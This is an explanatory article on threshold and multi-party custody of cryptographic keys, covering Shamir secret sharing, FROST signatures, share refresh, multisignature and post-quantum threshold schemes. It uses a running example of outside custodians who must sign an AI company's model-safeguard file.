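# Independent multi-party custody of cryptographic keys and its legal exposure

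## What it means to divide a key among independent holders

Independent multi-party custody divides a cryptographic key, a secret number that can unlock a file or approve an action, among several people or organisations. Each holds a part, and none can use the key alone. Election organisers, cryptocurrency firms and the operators of the internet's naming system use versions of it, and an AI developer could too. Suppose a company keeps the rules and filters that restrict its model in one safeguard file, and its servers run the model only if five of seven outside custodians have signed that file. The seven might be two universities, an auditing firm, a civil-liberties group, a medical charity, a standards body and a retired judge.

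Suppose the company wants to loosen a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. An engineer edits the file and sends it to all seven custodians. Each custodian reads the change and, if they agree with it, applies their part of the key to the file and sends back the result. Once five results arrive, a program combines them into a single signature, which the engineer installs beside the file. Each server contains a verifier, a piece of software or a chip that checks the signature before the model starts. If the signature is valid, the model runs under the new rules. If fewer than five custodians agree, the program can't produce a signature and the old file stays in force.

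### Keys, signatures and the single operator

The signature relies on a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but computing the private key from the public key should be infeasible in practice. The signer uses the private key and the file to compute a third number, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. The company can therefore print the public key on its website and build it into every server, and still be unable to sign anything.

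All this assumes that nobody can guess the private key. *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) relays a case from October 2026 in which eight certificates of the Indian firm eMudhra, of the kind websites use to prove their identity, had very weak private keys. A key of that type is normally a number of about 116 digits. These were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, so anyone counting up from one would have found all eight in 237 steps.

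Key pairs can also keep things secret. Anyone can scramble a file with the public key, but only the private key, called a decryption key in this role, can make it readable again.

Organisations often keep a valuable private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs files with it without revealing it. This protects the key from theft but not from misuse by someone authorised to operate the device. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a bank employee who signs off on large payments and goes rogue. In the AI company, the rogue operator might be the management, because an HSM kept on the company's premises would sign whatever the chief executive wanted signed.

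A threshold replaces the single operator with a group of custodians. Under a t-of-n rule, any t of the n custodians can use the key together, but fewer cannot. A group large enough to use the key is called a quorum. In the example, t is 5 and n is 7. Each custodian may hold a complete key, in which case the verifier counts signatures, or a share of one key, which a mathematical procedure splits so that even four shares together reveal nothing about it. Custodians can keep their keys or shares in HSMs, but HSMs are no longer essential. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that some high-security users now manage divided keys entirely in software.

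Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley each published a method of splitting a key in 1979. Chaum notes in *How to Keep a Secret Alive* that his own, less elegant technique had appeared in a technical report a little earlier that year. Shamir (1979) began *How to Share a Secret* with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

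### Opening and approving

Custodians of a decryption key decide whether data can be decrypted, while custodians of a signing key decide whether an action goes ahead. The mathematics is closely related, but the custodians' positions are very different.

Suppose the seven custodians guarded an encrypted copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the decryption key gets out, whoever has it can read every file ever encrypted for that key and can pass the key on, and the custodians cannot make it secret again. It is safer for them to decrypt one file jointly without ever revealing the key, because this exposes only that file. They cannot undo that disclosure either, so someone who wants the file's contents has to succeed only once.

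Each signature covers one version of a file, so the company must ask the custodians to sign every change. Custodians who signed the March version can refuse to sign the April version, and a custodian who signed under threat can tell the others the next day and withhold the next signature. Old signatures stay valid, however, so the company could reinstall a laxer file that the custodians signed years earlier, unless each file carries a version number or expiry date and the verifier checks it. If a signing key leaks, the thief can approve anything until the servers switch to a new public key. After the switch, the stolen key is useless, whereas a stolen decryption key can open the old files for as long as copies of them exist.

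In *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, Desmedt and Slinko (2019) distinguish between using a divided key to decrypt and using it to sign. An organisation wants to read every message it receives, so decrypting is almost routine. But someone can lose their job for signing a harmful message. Signers therefore act as experts who approve or reject, and refusing may be the most useful thing they do. One of Desmedt and Slinko's examples is the launch of a nuclear missile in the former Soviet Union, which required two of the three top officials.

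Holders also have different incentives when they reconstruct a secret than when they sign jointly. Desmedt and Slinko take up an earlier model by Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague, in which every holder wants to learn the secret and wants as few others as possible to learn it. A holder who keeps quiet while just enough of the others reveal their shares learns the secret, and the others don't. Everybody sees this, so everybody keeps quiet and nobody learns the secret. With a joint signature, nobody gains by signing last, and a share of the signing key is a meaningless string of digits to an honest holder.

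An attacker would want the whole signing key, which is a reason never to assemble it. Shamir gave the example of a company whose executives carry magnetic cards. The cheque-signing machine accepts any three cards, assembles a temporary copy of the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Desmedt and Slinko argue that the key should not exist in one place even for that moment, and that the signers should apply their shares directly to the document. They seem to be right, at least where the signers do not trust whoever runs the machine, because someone who tampers with it during one signing can take the key and then sign any cheque without the executives.

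### Capture and blockage

Custody can fail because a quorum approves something it should not. The company might bribe, deceive or wear down five of the seven custodians, or a thief might copy five shares without the holders noticing. The threshold t measures resistance to such failures. Under Shamir's rule of three signatures per cheque, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The AI company needs five because it holds no share itself.

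The arrangement can also fail because too few custodians remain to approve use of the key. If b of the n custodians have lost their shares, died or refused, n − b remain, and the key is unusable when n − b < t. Since these are whole numbers, that means n − b ≤ t − 1, or b ≥ n − t + 1. The smallest group that can block use of the key, the blocking group, therefore has n − t + 1 members.

| Rule | Custodians needed to use or misuse the key (t) | Blocking group (n − t + 1) |
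|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

A recent election illustrates the top two rows. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, had to annul its election. The voting system encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the decryption key. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee permanently lost his part, which made the result impossible to recover. Heise's *WTF*, a news report, says the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. They reran the vote under a 2-of-3 rule. Losing one part no longer makes the result unrecoverable, but two trustees acting together can now read individual votes, which the original rule prevented by requiring all three parts.

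They could have avoided that trade-off only by adding trustees. The two numbers in each row of the table add up to n + 1, so with a fixed set of custodians, every step that makes capture harder makes blockage easier. To guard a key, Shamir suggested balancing the two by setting n at 2t − 1. With seven custodians, that means a 4-of-7 scheme, in which the key survives the loss of any three shares and a thief gains nothing by stealing any three. The AI company in the example guards more against capture than blockage, since a change needs five approvals and three refusals can stop it. That is defensible where blockage leaves the existing safeguards in force and capture removes them.

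Blocking a change is sometimes what the scheme is meant to do. Shamir wanted a large enough majority to be able to act and a large enough minority to be able to stop it, so three custodians who refuse to loosen the pathogen filter are doing their job. Blocking is a failure when the change is a good one, for instance if the filter is refusing ordinary questions from hospital laboratories, and three custodians have lost their shares or do not bother to reply.

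The risk that key holders won't bother to sign deserves more attention than it usually gets. Desmedt and Slinko model a group in which every member would benefit from an approval, but signing takes time or carries responsibility. They look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no member can do better by changing course alone. Leaving aside members for whom signing and not signing are equally good, there are two kinds. In one, exactly the required number sign, each of whom values the result above the burden of signing, and the rest do not. In the other, nobody signs, because signing alone is a burden and achieves nothing. A 5-of-7 group can therefore fail to approve a change that all seven favour. The model leaves out salaries, deadlines and embarrassment, which suggests that custodians should have incentives like these to sign.

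Losing custodians also causes trouble before the blocking group is complete. Chaum, who called the holders trustees, noticed that as some of them drop out, the rest become more powerful. If two of the seven custodians have gone, the remaining five are still a quorum, but each of them now has a veto and can demand something in return for not using it. Chaum proposed letting the remaining trustees replace a lost one, which works only while they still form a quorum.

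When too few custodians remain to form a quorum, the consequences again depend on what the key was for. The cryptologists' ballots can never be read. If the lost key was a signing key, the company can in principle generate a new one, appoint new custodians and configure its servers to trust the new public key. But if the company can make that last change alone, it could have bypassed the custodians all along, and if the change needs the old quorum's approval, nobody can make it and the safeguards have to stay as they are.

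### Three conditions

The custodians must actually be independent of one another. A 5-of-7 rule creates five obstacles only if overcoming one does not help with the next. Seven custodians who keep their shares with the same cloud provider, or depend on the same donor, may in effect be a single custodian. Brandão and colleagues point out that a threshold does not by itself make a system more secure than an ordinary one, and that the extra components and the channels between them can give an attacker more targets. Some of the systems they describe deliberately use different locations, operators, operating systems and vendors.

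The verifier must be impossible to bypass. An encrypted file is unreadable without the key wherever it is stored, provided no plain copy exists. A missing signature, however, stops the model only because the verifier checks for it. A company that can edit the verifier, replace the public key inside it, or copy the weights to a server without a verifier can therefore ignore the custodians.

Forging the signature would have the same effect, and this risk is no longer purely theoretical. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal offices stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the algorithms. Two days later, Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected unofficial accounts, which point to RSA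 and elliptic curves, both used for signatures. An outsider who can compute the private key from the public one can sign without any of the holders, however high the threshold.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the signature standards that a quantum computer would endanger and the ones to adopt instead. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends more on a system's ability to change algorithms than on faith in any one of them. Such a change is awkward under divided custody, because the verifier needs a way to accept a new algorithm and public key, but the company must not be able to make the change on its own.

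Finally, legal orders must not determine whether the custodians produce a signature. A compulsion order is any legally binding demand that a custodian disclose a share, use it or refrain from using it. Orders that make five custodians disclose or use their shares produce a valid signature, which passes verification just as a voluntary one would. Three orders not to sign are enough to block every change. A government with power over the company may not need the custodians, since it can order the company to remove the verifier.

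## How a key is split and used in parts

Shamir's method encodes the key in a curve and gives each custodian one point on it. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so a rule that lets any three custodians act uses a parabola. The 5-of-7 rule uses a polynomial of degree four, which takes five points to determine. The method is the same for both, and the parabola is simple enough to work out by hand.

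### A parabola modulo 31

All the arithmetic is modulo 31, which means that only the remainder after division by 31 counts, so 35 becomes 4. Suppose the key is 13. The dealer, the person or program that does the splitting, draws two random numbers, here 7 and 2, and writes down

f(x) = 13 + 7x + 2x²

The key is f(0). Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 22. Custodian 2 receives f(2) = 35, which reduces to 4 modulo 31, and custodian 3 receives f(3) = 52, which reduces to 21. The dealer could supply up to 30 custodians from the same curve.

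To recover the key, the custodians multiply each share by a weight and add up the results. A custodian's weight depends only on who else is taking part: for each other participant, divide that participant's number by the difference between it and the custodian's own, then multiply these fractions together. With custodians 1, 2 and 3 present, the first has the weight 2/(2−1) × 3/(3−1) = 3. The other two weights come out as −3 and 1, and so

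3·22 − 3·4 + 21 = 75

Dividing 75 by 31 leaves 13, the key.

If only custodians 1 and 2 meet, they can calculate 3·22 − 3·4 = 54, which is 23 modulo 31, so they know that the key is 23 plus the missing share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, and each would give a different key. A key of 0, for instance, fits the curve 11x + 11x², which also gives 22 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. For each of the 31 possible keys, exactly one parabola passes through the two known points. Since the dealer drew the coefficients at random, all of these parabolas are equally likely, and the two custodians know no more about the key than a stranger does. More computing power would not help them. Real systems use a prime of about 76 digits instead of 31, which makes guessing the key impractical too.

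### Checking the dealer and then doing without one

A dishonest or careless dealer can hand out points that do not lie on one curve. Different groups of custodians would then recover different keys, and nobody would notice before the first attempt to use the key. Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check their share when they receive it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) includes a version that Paul Feldman published in 1987.

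It relies on a public number g in a system of arithmetic where raising g to a power is easy but working back from the result to the exponent is infeasible. The dealer publishes g^13, g^7 and g^2, one for each coefficient of the curve. Custodian 3, whose share is 21, then checks that

g^21 = g^13 · (g^7)^3 · (g^2)^9

The right-hand side is g raised to f(3), so the equation holds only if the share lies on the published curve. A toy version uses g = 2 and works modulo 2^31 − 1. Under that modulus 2^31 equals 1, so exponents wrap round at 31, just as the shares do. The dealer publishes 8,192, 128 and 4, and the exponents on the right add up to 13 + 21 + 18 = 52, which wraps round to 21, the value of f(3). Real systems use elliptic curves instead, because anyone can read the exponent off a power of two. The custodians must also confirm that they have all seen the same published numbers, because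 a dealer could otherwise give each of them numbers for a different f.

A dealer who passes this test still knows the key. Connolly and colleagues write that the custodians have to trust the dealer to use good random numbers, keep them secret and delete them afterwards. If the AI company in the example acted as dealer and kept a copy of the number 13, it could sign whatever it liked, and no later check would reveal the copy.

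Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each custodian draws a random number, splits it among the whole group by Shamir's method, and adds up the shares received. The sum is that custodian's share of the key, which is the total of all the random numbers. Three custodians who draw 4, 20 and 20 share the key 44, which is 13 modulo 31, although none of them computes it. They can still compute the public key by multiplying g^4, g^20 and g^20. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) sets up shared secrets by this kind of addition, but also requires everyone to commit to a contribution before seeing anyone else's, so that the last to contribute cannot choose a number that steers the total.

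Barbaraci and colleagues judge the dealerless setup more secure but arguably more complex. The complexity seems worth accepting for the seven custodians, since they rarely set up the key and the most likely dealer is the company they are supposed to constrain.

### Signing without assembling the key

In a threshold signature scheme, each custodian applies a share of the key directly to the file, as Desmedt and Slinko recommend, so the whole key never exists in one place. FROST, which Connolly and colleagues specify, is a threshold scheme for Schnorr signatures, a widely used type whose arithmetic suits splitting.

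A single Schnorr signer has a private key s and a public key P = g^s. To sign a file m, the signer draws a fresh secret number r, the nonce, and computes R = g^r. A hash function H, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, then gives c = H(R, P, m). The signer computes

z = r + c·s

and the signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier computes c in the same way and checks that g^z = R · P^c. With the toy key 13, a nonce of 16 and c = 6, z is 16 + 78 = 94, which is 1.

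A signer who uses a nonce twice reveals the key. If the next file produces c = 7 and the nonce is still 16, z is 107, which reduces to 14. Subtracting the earlier result from this one gives the key, 14 − 1 = 13.

In FROST a coordinator passes messages between the signers, and the signing takes two rounds.

In round one, each participating custodian i draws two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.

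In round two, the coordinator sends every participant the file m and the full list L of these values. Each custodian uses two hash functions, H₁ and H₂, to compute

- ρᵢ = H₁(P, m, L, i), the binding factor
- R, the product of Dⱼ · Eⱼ^ρⱼ over all participants j
- c = H₂(R, P, m)
- zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·wᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is the custodian's share and wᵢ its weight from Shamir's method

The custodian sends back zᵢ and deletes both nonces. The coordinator adds up the zᵢ to get z and publishes (R, z).

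This works because the weighted shares add up to the key. Suppose the toy custodians' nonce parts dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ are 5, 9 and 2, and c is again 6. They send 5 + 6·3·22, 9 − 6·3·4 and 2 + 6·21, which are 29, 30 and 4 modulo 31. The total is 63, which is 1 modulo 31, the same value that a single signer obtained above with the whole key and the nonce 16. The nonces mask the shares, so nobody learns a share from the numbers sent. The binding factor ties each contribution to one file and one list of participants, which protects against forgery attacks that worked on earlier schemes of this kind.

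The verifier sees an ordinary signature. Two of the variants that Connolly and colleagues define produce Ed25519 and Ed448 signatures, two common types that existing software can verify without changes.

The company could act as coordinator without gaining the power to sign, because the role involves no secret information. But a coordinator can refuse to run the protocol, which would matter if the custodians wanted to approve a stricter filter that the company disliked. Connolly and colleagues describe a variant without a coordinator, in which the signers send messages directly to one another. They also recommend that signers check what they are signing, since the protocol would also produce a valid signature for a harmful file.

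FROST also needs everyone who starts a signing session to finish it. A custodian who sends a wrong number makes the signature invalid, though the coordinator can identify who sent it by checking each zᵢ against that custodian's public value, g^sᵢ. A custodian who stops answering halts the session. The coordinator then has to start again with a different five, or use ROAST, an add-on protocol designed to produce a signature despite these disruptions.

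### Stolen shares and departing custodians

A custody arrangement may last for decades, and a patient thief could copy one share every few years. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues observed in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995) that ordinary sharing is safe only if the thief gets fewer shares than the threshold over the secret's whole life. They proposed renewing the shares at intervals without changing the secret. Shares from one period are then useless in the next, so an attacker has to break into most of the servers during the same period, as Amir Herzberg explained in the mailing-list post *Re: Timed-release crypto* (1995).

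*Module refresh*, the documentation of a FROST software library, describes how the renewal works. Each custodian draws a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0 and sends every other custodian one point on it. Each then adds the points it receives to its existing share. The new shares lie on a different curve with the same value at zero, which is the key.

Suppose the custodians' polynomials in the toy example add up to 5x + 9x². Working modulo 31, this adds 14, 15 and 3 to the shares, which change from 22, 4 and 21 to 5, 19 and 24. Recovery gives 3·5 − 3·19 + 24 = −18, which is 13, as before. A thief who combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 3·22 − 3·4 + 24 = 78, which is 16 instead of 13.

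Custodians can hand over to successors through a similar step called resharing, even if the number of custodians or the threshold changes. Each member of a quorum of the old group treats their weighted share as a small secret and splits it among the new group. The toy custodians' weighted shares are 66, −12 and 21, or 4, 19 and 21 modulo 31. These add up to 44, which is 13 modulo 31, the original key. Each new custodian adds up the pieces they receive to get a share of the same key. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares*, a guide for FROST users, lists other possible changes, including repairing a lost share, enrolling a member and removing one. All of these changes keep the same public key and need at least a threshold of participants, sometimes everyone.

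The weakness of both procedures is that old shares still work with one another. A report led by aragirtas on the forum of Obol, a project that divides the keys of blockchain validators among several operators, gives the example of a group whose threshold rose from three to four. Two operators who have left can combine their old shares with the old share of one malicious operator who stayed, and so reconstruct the key with three shares even though the current rule requires four.

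The same could happen to the AI company's custodians. Suppose three of the seven leave over the years and keep their shares. Two serving custodians who also kept their shares from that time would complete a quorum, so a briber would need to corrupt only two people currently in office. The custodians must therefore destroy their old shares after every refresh. This is hard to prove, because a witness can watch someone wipe a device but cannot know that no copy exists. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, describe secure erasure as a common assumption in this field and study how to do without it. Until such methods are in use, the group can occasionally generate a new key. This makes every earlier share useless, but it requires changing the public key in every verifier.

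### Three ways to require five custodians

The company can also enforce a 5-of-7 rule without splitting a key. In multisignature, each custodian holds a complete key and the verifier counts signatures. Alternatively, the company can keep one whole key in an HSM that signs only after five custodians have inserted their cards, much as the operators of the internet's root zone do.

Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, gives a test for comparing such designs. A design has what she calls unilateral-signing resistance if it meets two conditions. First, no participant, dealer or trusted component may, at any time from setup onwards, hold or be able to reconstruct enough material to authorise an action alone. Second, an attacker who controls fewer than t of the approving parties must not be able to produce an authorisation that the verifier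 accepts.

| Design | Can others identify the signers later? | How can the group replace a custodian? | Could one device sign alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven keys, with a verifier that counts signatures | Yes, from the signatures | Change the verifier's list of public keys | No, unless an administrator can bypass the count |
| One divided key and a threshold signature | Only from records of the signing session | Reshare the key and destroy the old shares | No, if the custodians generated the key jointly |
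| A whole key in an HSM that requires five cards | Only from records of the approvals | Authorise a new card | Yes, the HSM |

The HSM design fails the test because the device holds the complete key. In normal use it requires five cards to sign, but an attacker who breaks its controls can sign without any. Porechna notes that practical attacks through HSMs' programming interfaces are known, but she still considers the design a practical bridge for systems that accept only one ordinary signature. It suits a group that trusts the people who house and maintain the device, so the AI company's own premises are unsuitable.

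A threshold scheme can fail the same test if a dealer created the key, even if the signing itself is flawless. Multisignature avoids this problem because no master key ever exists. It also lets everyone see which five custodians approved a change, which makes them accountable but also identifies them to anyone who wants to bribe or threaten the signers.

Multisignature also makes it easier to handle a custodian's departure. Once the verifier removes the custodian's public key from its list, the matching private key is useless, even if no one destroyed it. Five of the existing custodians should have to sign each new version of the list.

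When each custodian holds a complete key, a thief can steal the keys one at a time over a long period. As Porechna explains in her paper on threshold authorisation, custodians cannot refresh a complete key as they can a share, so a stolen key stays dangerous until its owner registers a new one. She proposes a "dual gate", in which custodians sign with ordinary keys and each also contributes a share of a one-time secret made up of two numbers, k₁ and k₂. The verifier checks the signatures and then combines the shares into a seal, k₁·x + k₂, where x is a number computed from the action being approved. Someone with five stolen signing keys but no shares cannot produce the seal, and the custodians can refresh unused shares on a schedule. However, they have to store a stock of shares, use each set only once and keep track of which sets they have used.

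For the seven custodians, plain multisignature with regular key changes looks like the best choice, because the company writes its own verifier, which can count signatures as easily as check one. Threshold signatures are more useful where the verifier accepts only one signature and cannot be changed.

### What post-quantum signatures change

FROST is secure only while nobody can work out s from g^s, which a large quantum computer could do. According to Porechna's paper on threshold authorisation, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The standard replacement, ML-DSA, is based on high-dimensional lattice problems, and its signing is much harder to divide than Schnorr signing.

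An ML-DSA signer computes z = y + c·s₁, which resembles the Schnorr formula, with y as the nonce and s₁ as part of the private key. But z must stay within narrow limits, both to meet the standard and to avoid revealing information about the key, so the signer discards unsuitable attempts and starts again. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a group must decide together whether to discard an attempt, without any member seeing it first. According to *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), adding up many custodians' contributions also makes the numbers larger, which weakens the signature.

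Both teams have nevertheless built working schemes whose signatures pass the standard ML-DSA check. Celi and colleagues give settings for up to six parties, and their scheme stays secure even if most of the parties are corrupt. Each party exchanges between 21 kilobytes and about one megabyte per signature on average, and a signing attempt between continents takes less than a second. The scheme can support a few more parties with more traffic. Seven custodians would need settings beyond the published ones, but the extra traffic would hardly matter if they spend days studying a file before signing it.

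Bienstock and colleagues allow any number of parties but assume that most of them are honest. According to Celi and colleagues' comparison, signing among five parties takes an average of 23 or 79 rounds of messages, depending on the settings, plus further rounds beforehand. The honest-majority assumption is a more serious problem than the number of rounds, because a 5-of-7 rule should hold even if four of the seven custodians, a majority, are corrupt.

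*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) gives the condition for its honest-majority version as N ≥ 2T − 1, where T is the threshold and N the number of parties. The formula reflects a general feature of calculating with shares. When custodians multiply two shared numbers, the hidden polynomials are multiplied too, so the degree doubles from T − 1 to 2T − 2, and determining the result takes 2T − 1 points. A threshold of five would need at least nine custodians. A 4-of-7 rule meets the condition exactly, but *TALUS* builds each nonce from the contributions of 2T − 1 parties, which here means all seven. Custodians can prepare nonces in advance, but a single absent custodian could eventually hold up signing.

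In return, the parties need only two rounds once they know what to sign. Kao and Chang also offer a one-round version for any T and N, but it relies on a trusted enclave (a protected area inside a processor), which brings back some dependence on a single device. Each signature leaks a little information about the key, so they require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. A bank might reach that limit quickly, but an AI company that changed its safeguard file every day would take more than 40 years.

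The other standard replacement, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions. In her survey of designs, Porechna reports that Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas showed in 2026 that threshold signing of this kind, without a dealer or advance preparation, can protect against a corrupt majority only if the custodians compute the hash function jointly, which is very resource-intensive. She also describes PRAWNS, a hash-based design still at the preview stage, which requires t > (n + f)/2 when f parties are corrupt. With five of seven, f can be at most two, which is again too few.

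Multisignature avoids these difficulties because each custodian can sign with standard ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, and the verifier only has to count valid signatures. Custodians can also switch algorithms one at a time, but the keys not yet replaced can weaken the group's security during the changeover. If three of the seven custodians still used old keys that an attacker could break, the attacker would need only two of the others. Porechna found no design in her survey that produces one standard signature, prevents any component from signing alone and lets the group change algorithms without rebuilding the threshold system. She presents this as a pattern in existing designs and does not claim that such a system is impossible.

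A signature made with a divided ML-DSA key may eventually also show which parties signed, which would remove one advantage of counting separate signatures. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) announces a scheme from the firm Silence Laboratories with an extension that binds the quorum's identity to a standard ML-DSA signature without changing the signature's format.

### Where standardisation stands

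The FROST specification records the consensus of a cryptography research group and is not an official internet standard. NIST, which standardised ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for single signers, is now collecting threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) set out the terms in January. The process starts with previews, in which teams present their plans, followed by full packages and then analysis.

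The previews ended in October 2026. NIST's project page lists 60 numbered entries from three rounds. They include FROST, Quorus and TALUS, as well as schemes for computing on encrypted data. Each full package must contain a technical specification, open-source code, an experimental evaluation and notes on patents. The TALUS team has indicated that patents may apply to its scheme. After the last preview talks, NIST still had to confirm the submission deadlines.

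Even a successful package will not automatically become a standard. According to Brandão and Peralta, the public analysis will support a report that describes the schemes and may recommend further steps. A NIST standard for dividing an ML-DSA key is therefore probably years away.

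## Choosing the number of custodians and checking that they are independent

Shamir's method works with any threshold and any number of custodians, so whoever sets up the arrangement has to choose both. As a simple model to start from, suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of capture, meaning that a thief copies the share or someone can make the custodian sign on demand. Suppose also that what happens to one custodian doesn't change the chances for the others.

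### The risks of blockage and capture

With n custodians, the chance that at least k of them suffer an event of probability p is

P(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians out of n. Losses block the key once they reach the size of the blocking group, so the chance of blockage is P(n, n − t + 1, 0.05). An attacker needs a quorum, so the chance of capture is P(n, t, 0.05). Under a 2-of-3 rule both formulas give 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

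| Rule | Chance of blockage | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 and then to 4-of-7 lowers both the risk of a successful attack and the risk of blockage, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. A 5-of-7 rule gives an attacker about a 1 in 166,000 chance of success, but its blockage risk is about nineteen times that of 4-of-7.

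The results depend heavily on the 5%, which is only a guess. If both chances are 10%, blockage under 5-of-7 rises sevenfold to 2.6%, and capture rises almost thirtyfold to 0.018%. The results also depend on the period the 5% covers. If it is the chance of losing a share in one year, and nobody replaces the custodians who drop out, the chance that a 5-of-7 group can no longer sign after five years is close to 20%. Filling the empty seats at the end of each year cuts that to about 1.9%.

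### The cryptologists' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 rule in its annulled 2025 election for three directors and four officers. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The association used Helios, an open-source, browser-based voting system. Under the bylaws, the three members of the election committee served as trustees.

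In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain that each Helios trustee draws a number separately and the private key is the sum of these numbers. Other setups without a dealer also do this, but Helios trustees do not then split their numbers among the group. The key-generation program is about a dozen lines of code, short enough for a knowledgeable trustee to read on the spot, but the method has no redundancy, so the key cannot be recovered if any trustee's number is lost.

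When voting closed, two trustees uploaded their contributions. The third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Anyone could confirm on the election's public page that one contribution was missing. The association held the new vote from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Besides the change to 2-of-3, it promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla took his place.

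If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule would ruin about one election in seven. The true figure is probably lower for cryptographers who look after a key for a few weeks. A reader of Schneier's blog cited a *New York Times* article in which Ben Adida, who created Helios, said errors had been rare when the association used it. The AI company's seven custodians, however, would have to look after their shares for years.

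The new rule reduces the blockage risk in the model from 14.3% to 0.7%, but it makes capture 58 times as likely. Another comment on Schneier's blog proposed a 3-of-5 rule instead. This seems worth recruiting two more volunteers, because two dishonest trustees would still learn nothing, the election would survive the loss of two keys, and both risks would be about 0.12%.

A group that cannot find more volunteers can set up a 2-of-3 rule without new software. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting around a table, each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them hold all three keys.

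### How people look after their shares

Hardly anyone has measured how often people lose shares. *I Need this Back, Later!* (Wiese, Weinhold and colleagues, 2018) describes a field study of a 3-of-5 rule with physical shares. Eighteen participants each gave five shares, on paper or plastic key tags, to people they trusted, and later tried to collect enough of them. The material made no significant difference. Getting the shares back was practical but could take days or weeks. The margin of safety was thin, so the researchers recommended more shares and a higher threshold. The participants were students and the study only simulated the cryptography, so it is weak evidence about professional custodians. A delay of weeks would be tolerable for a planned change to the pathogen filter, but less so for an urgent repair.

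Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2020) that a scheme's security depends on decisions that the mathematics leaves to users. In one of their invented examples, a journalist, Alice, encrypts files from a source and splits the key among herself and two colleagues so that any two of the three shares can recover it. She then leaves the newspaper, and Bob, who inherits the story, has lost his share. He can read the files only because Alice left on good terms and still has her share. The encrypted files are on a single laptop in a bank's deposit box, and if someone takes the laptop, all three shares are useless.

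The largest recent review of key recovery, *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), found little evidence about how people behave. It compared 77 systems, mainly for cryptocurrency, that restore access after someone loses a key. Fifty-six had a prototype, but only three had a user study, and only one of those studies, the field study by Wiese and colleagues, involved dividing a secret among several people. None of the three studies tested how users behave under theft, coercion or legal dispute.

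The review also found that recovery methods move trust around without removing it. An attacker can bribe, trick or threaten any helper who can recover a lost key. Many designs do not specify what should happen after a recovery. In 46 of the 77 designs, the old secret or an equivalent one stays in use, and only two end with a refresh of the shares or of the group that holds them. This is a serious gap for custodians because someone who has lost a share cannot know that nobody found it. The group should therefore treat the share as stolen until it has refreshed the others.

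Backups make blockage less likely but capture more likely. Suppose each custodian keeps two copies of their share in separate places, and each copy has the same 5% chance of being lost and 5% chance of being stolen. The chance of losing both is 0.25%, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 9.75%. Under 5-of-7, the risk of blockage falls to less than one in a million, while the risk of capture rises from 0.0006% to 0.016%. Many groups would accept that trade-off, but these figures hold only if the copies are not all in the same safe.

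### When one event reaches several custodians

These calculations multiply small chances together, which is legitimate only if the custodians fail separately. Suppose a single event with a 2% chance would capture five of the seven at once. The risk of capture is then

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.000006) ≈ 0.02

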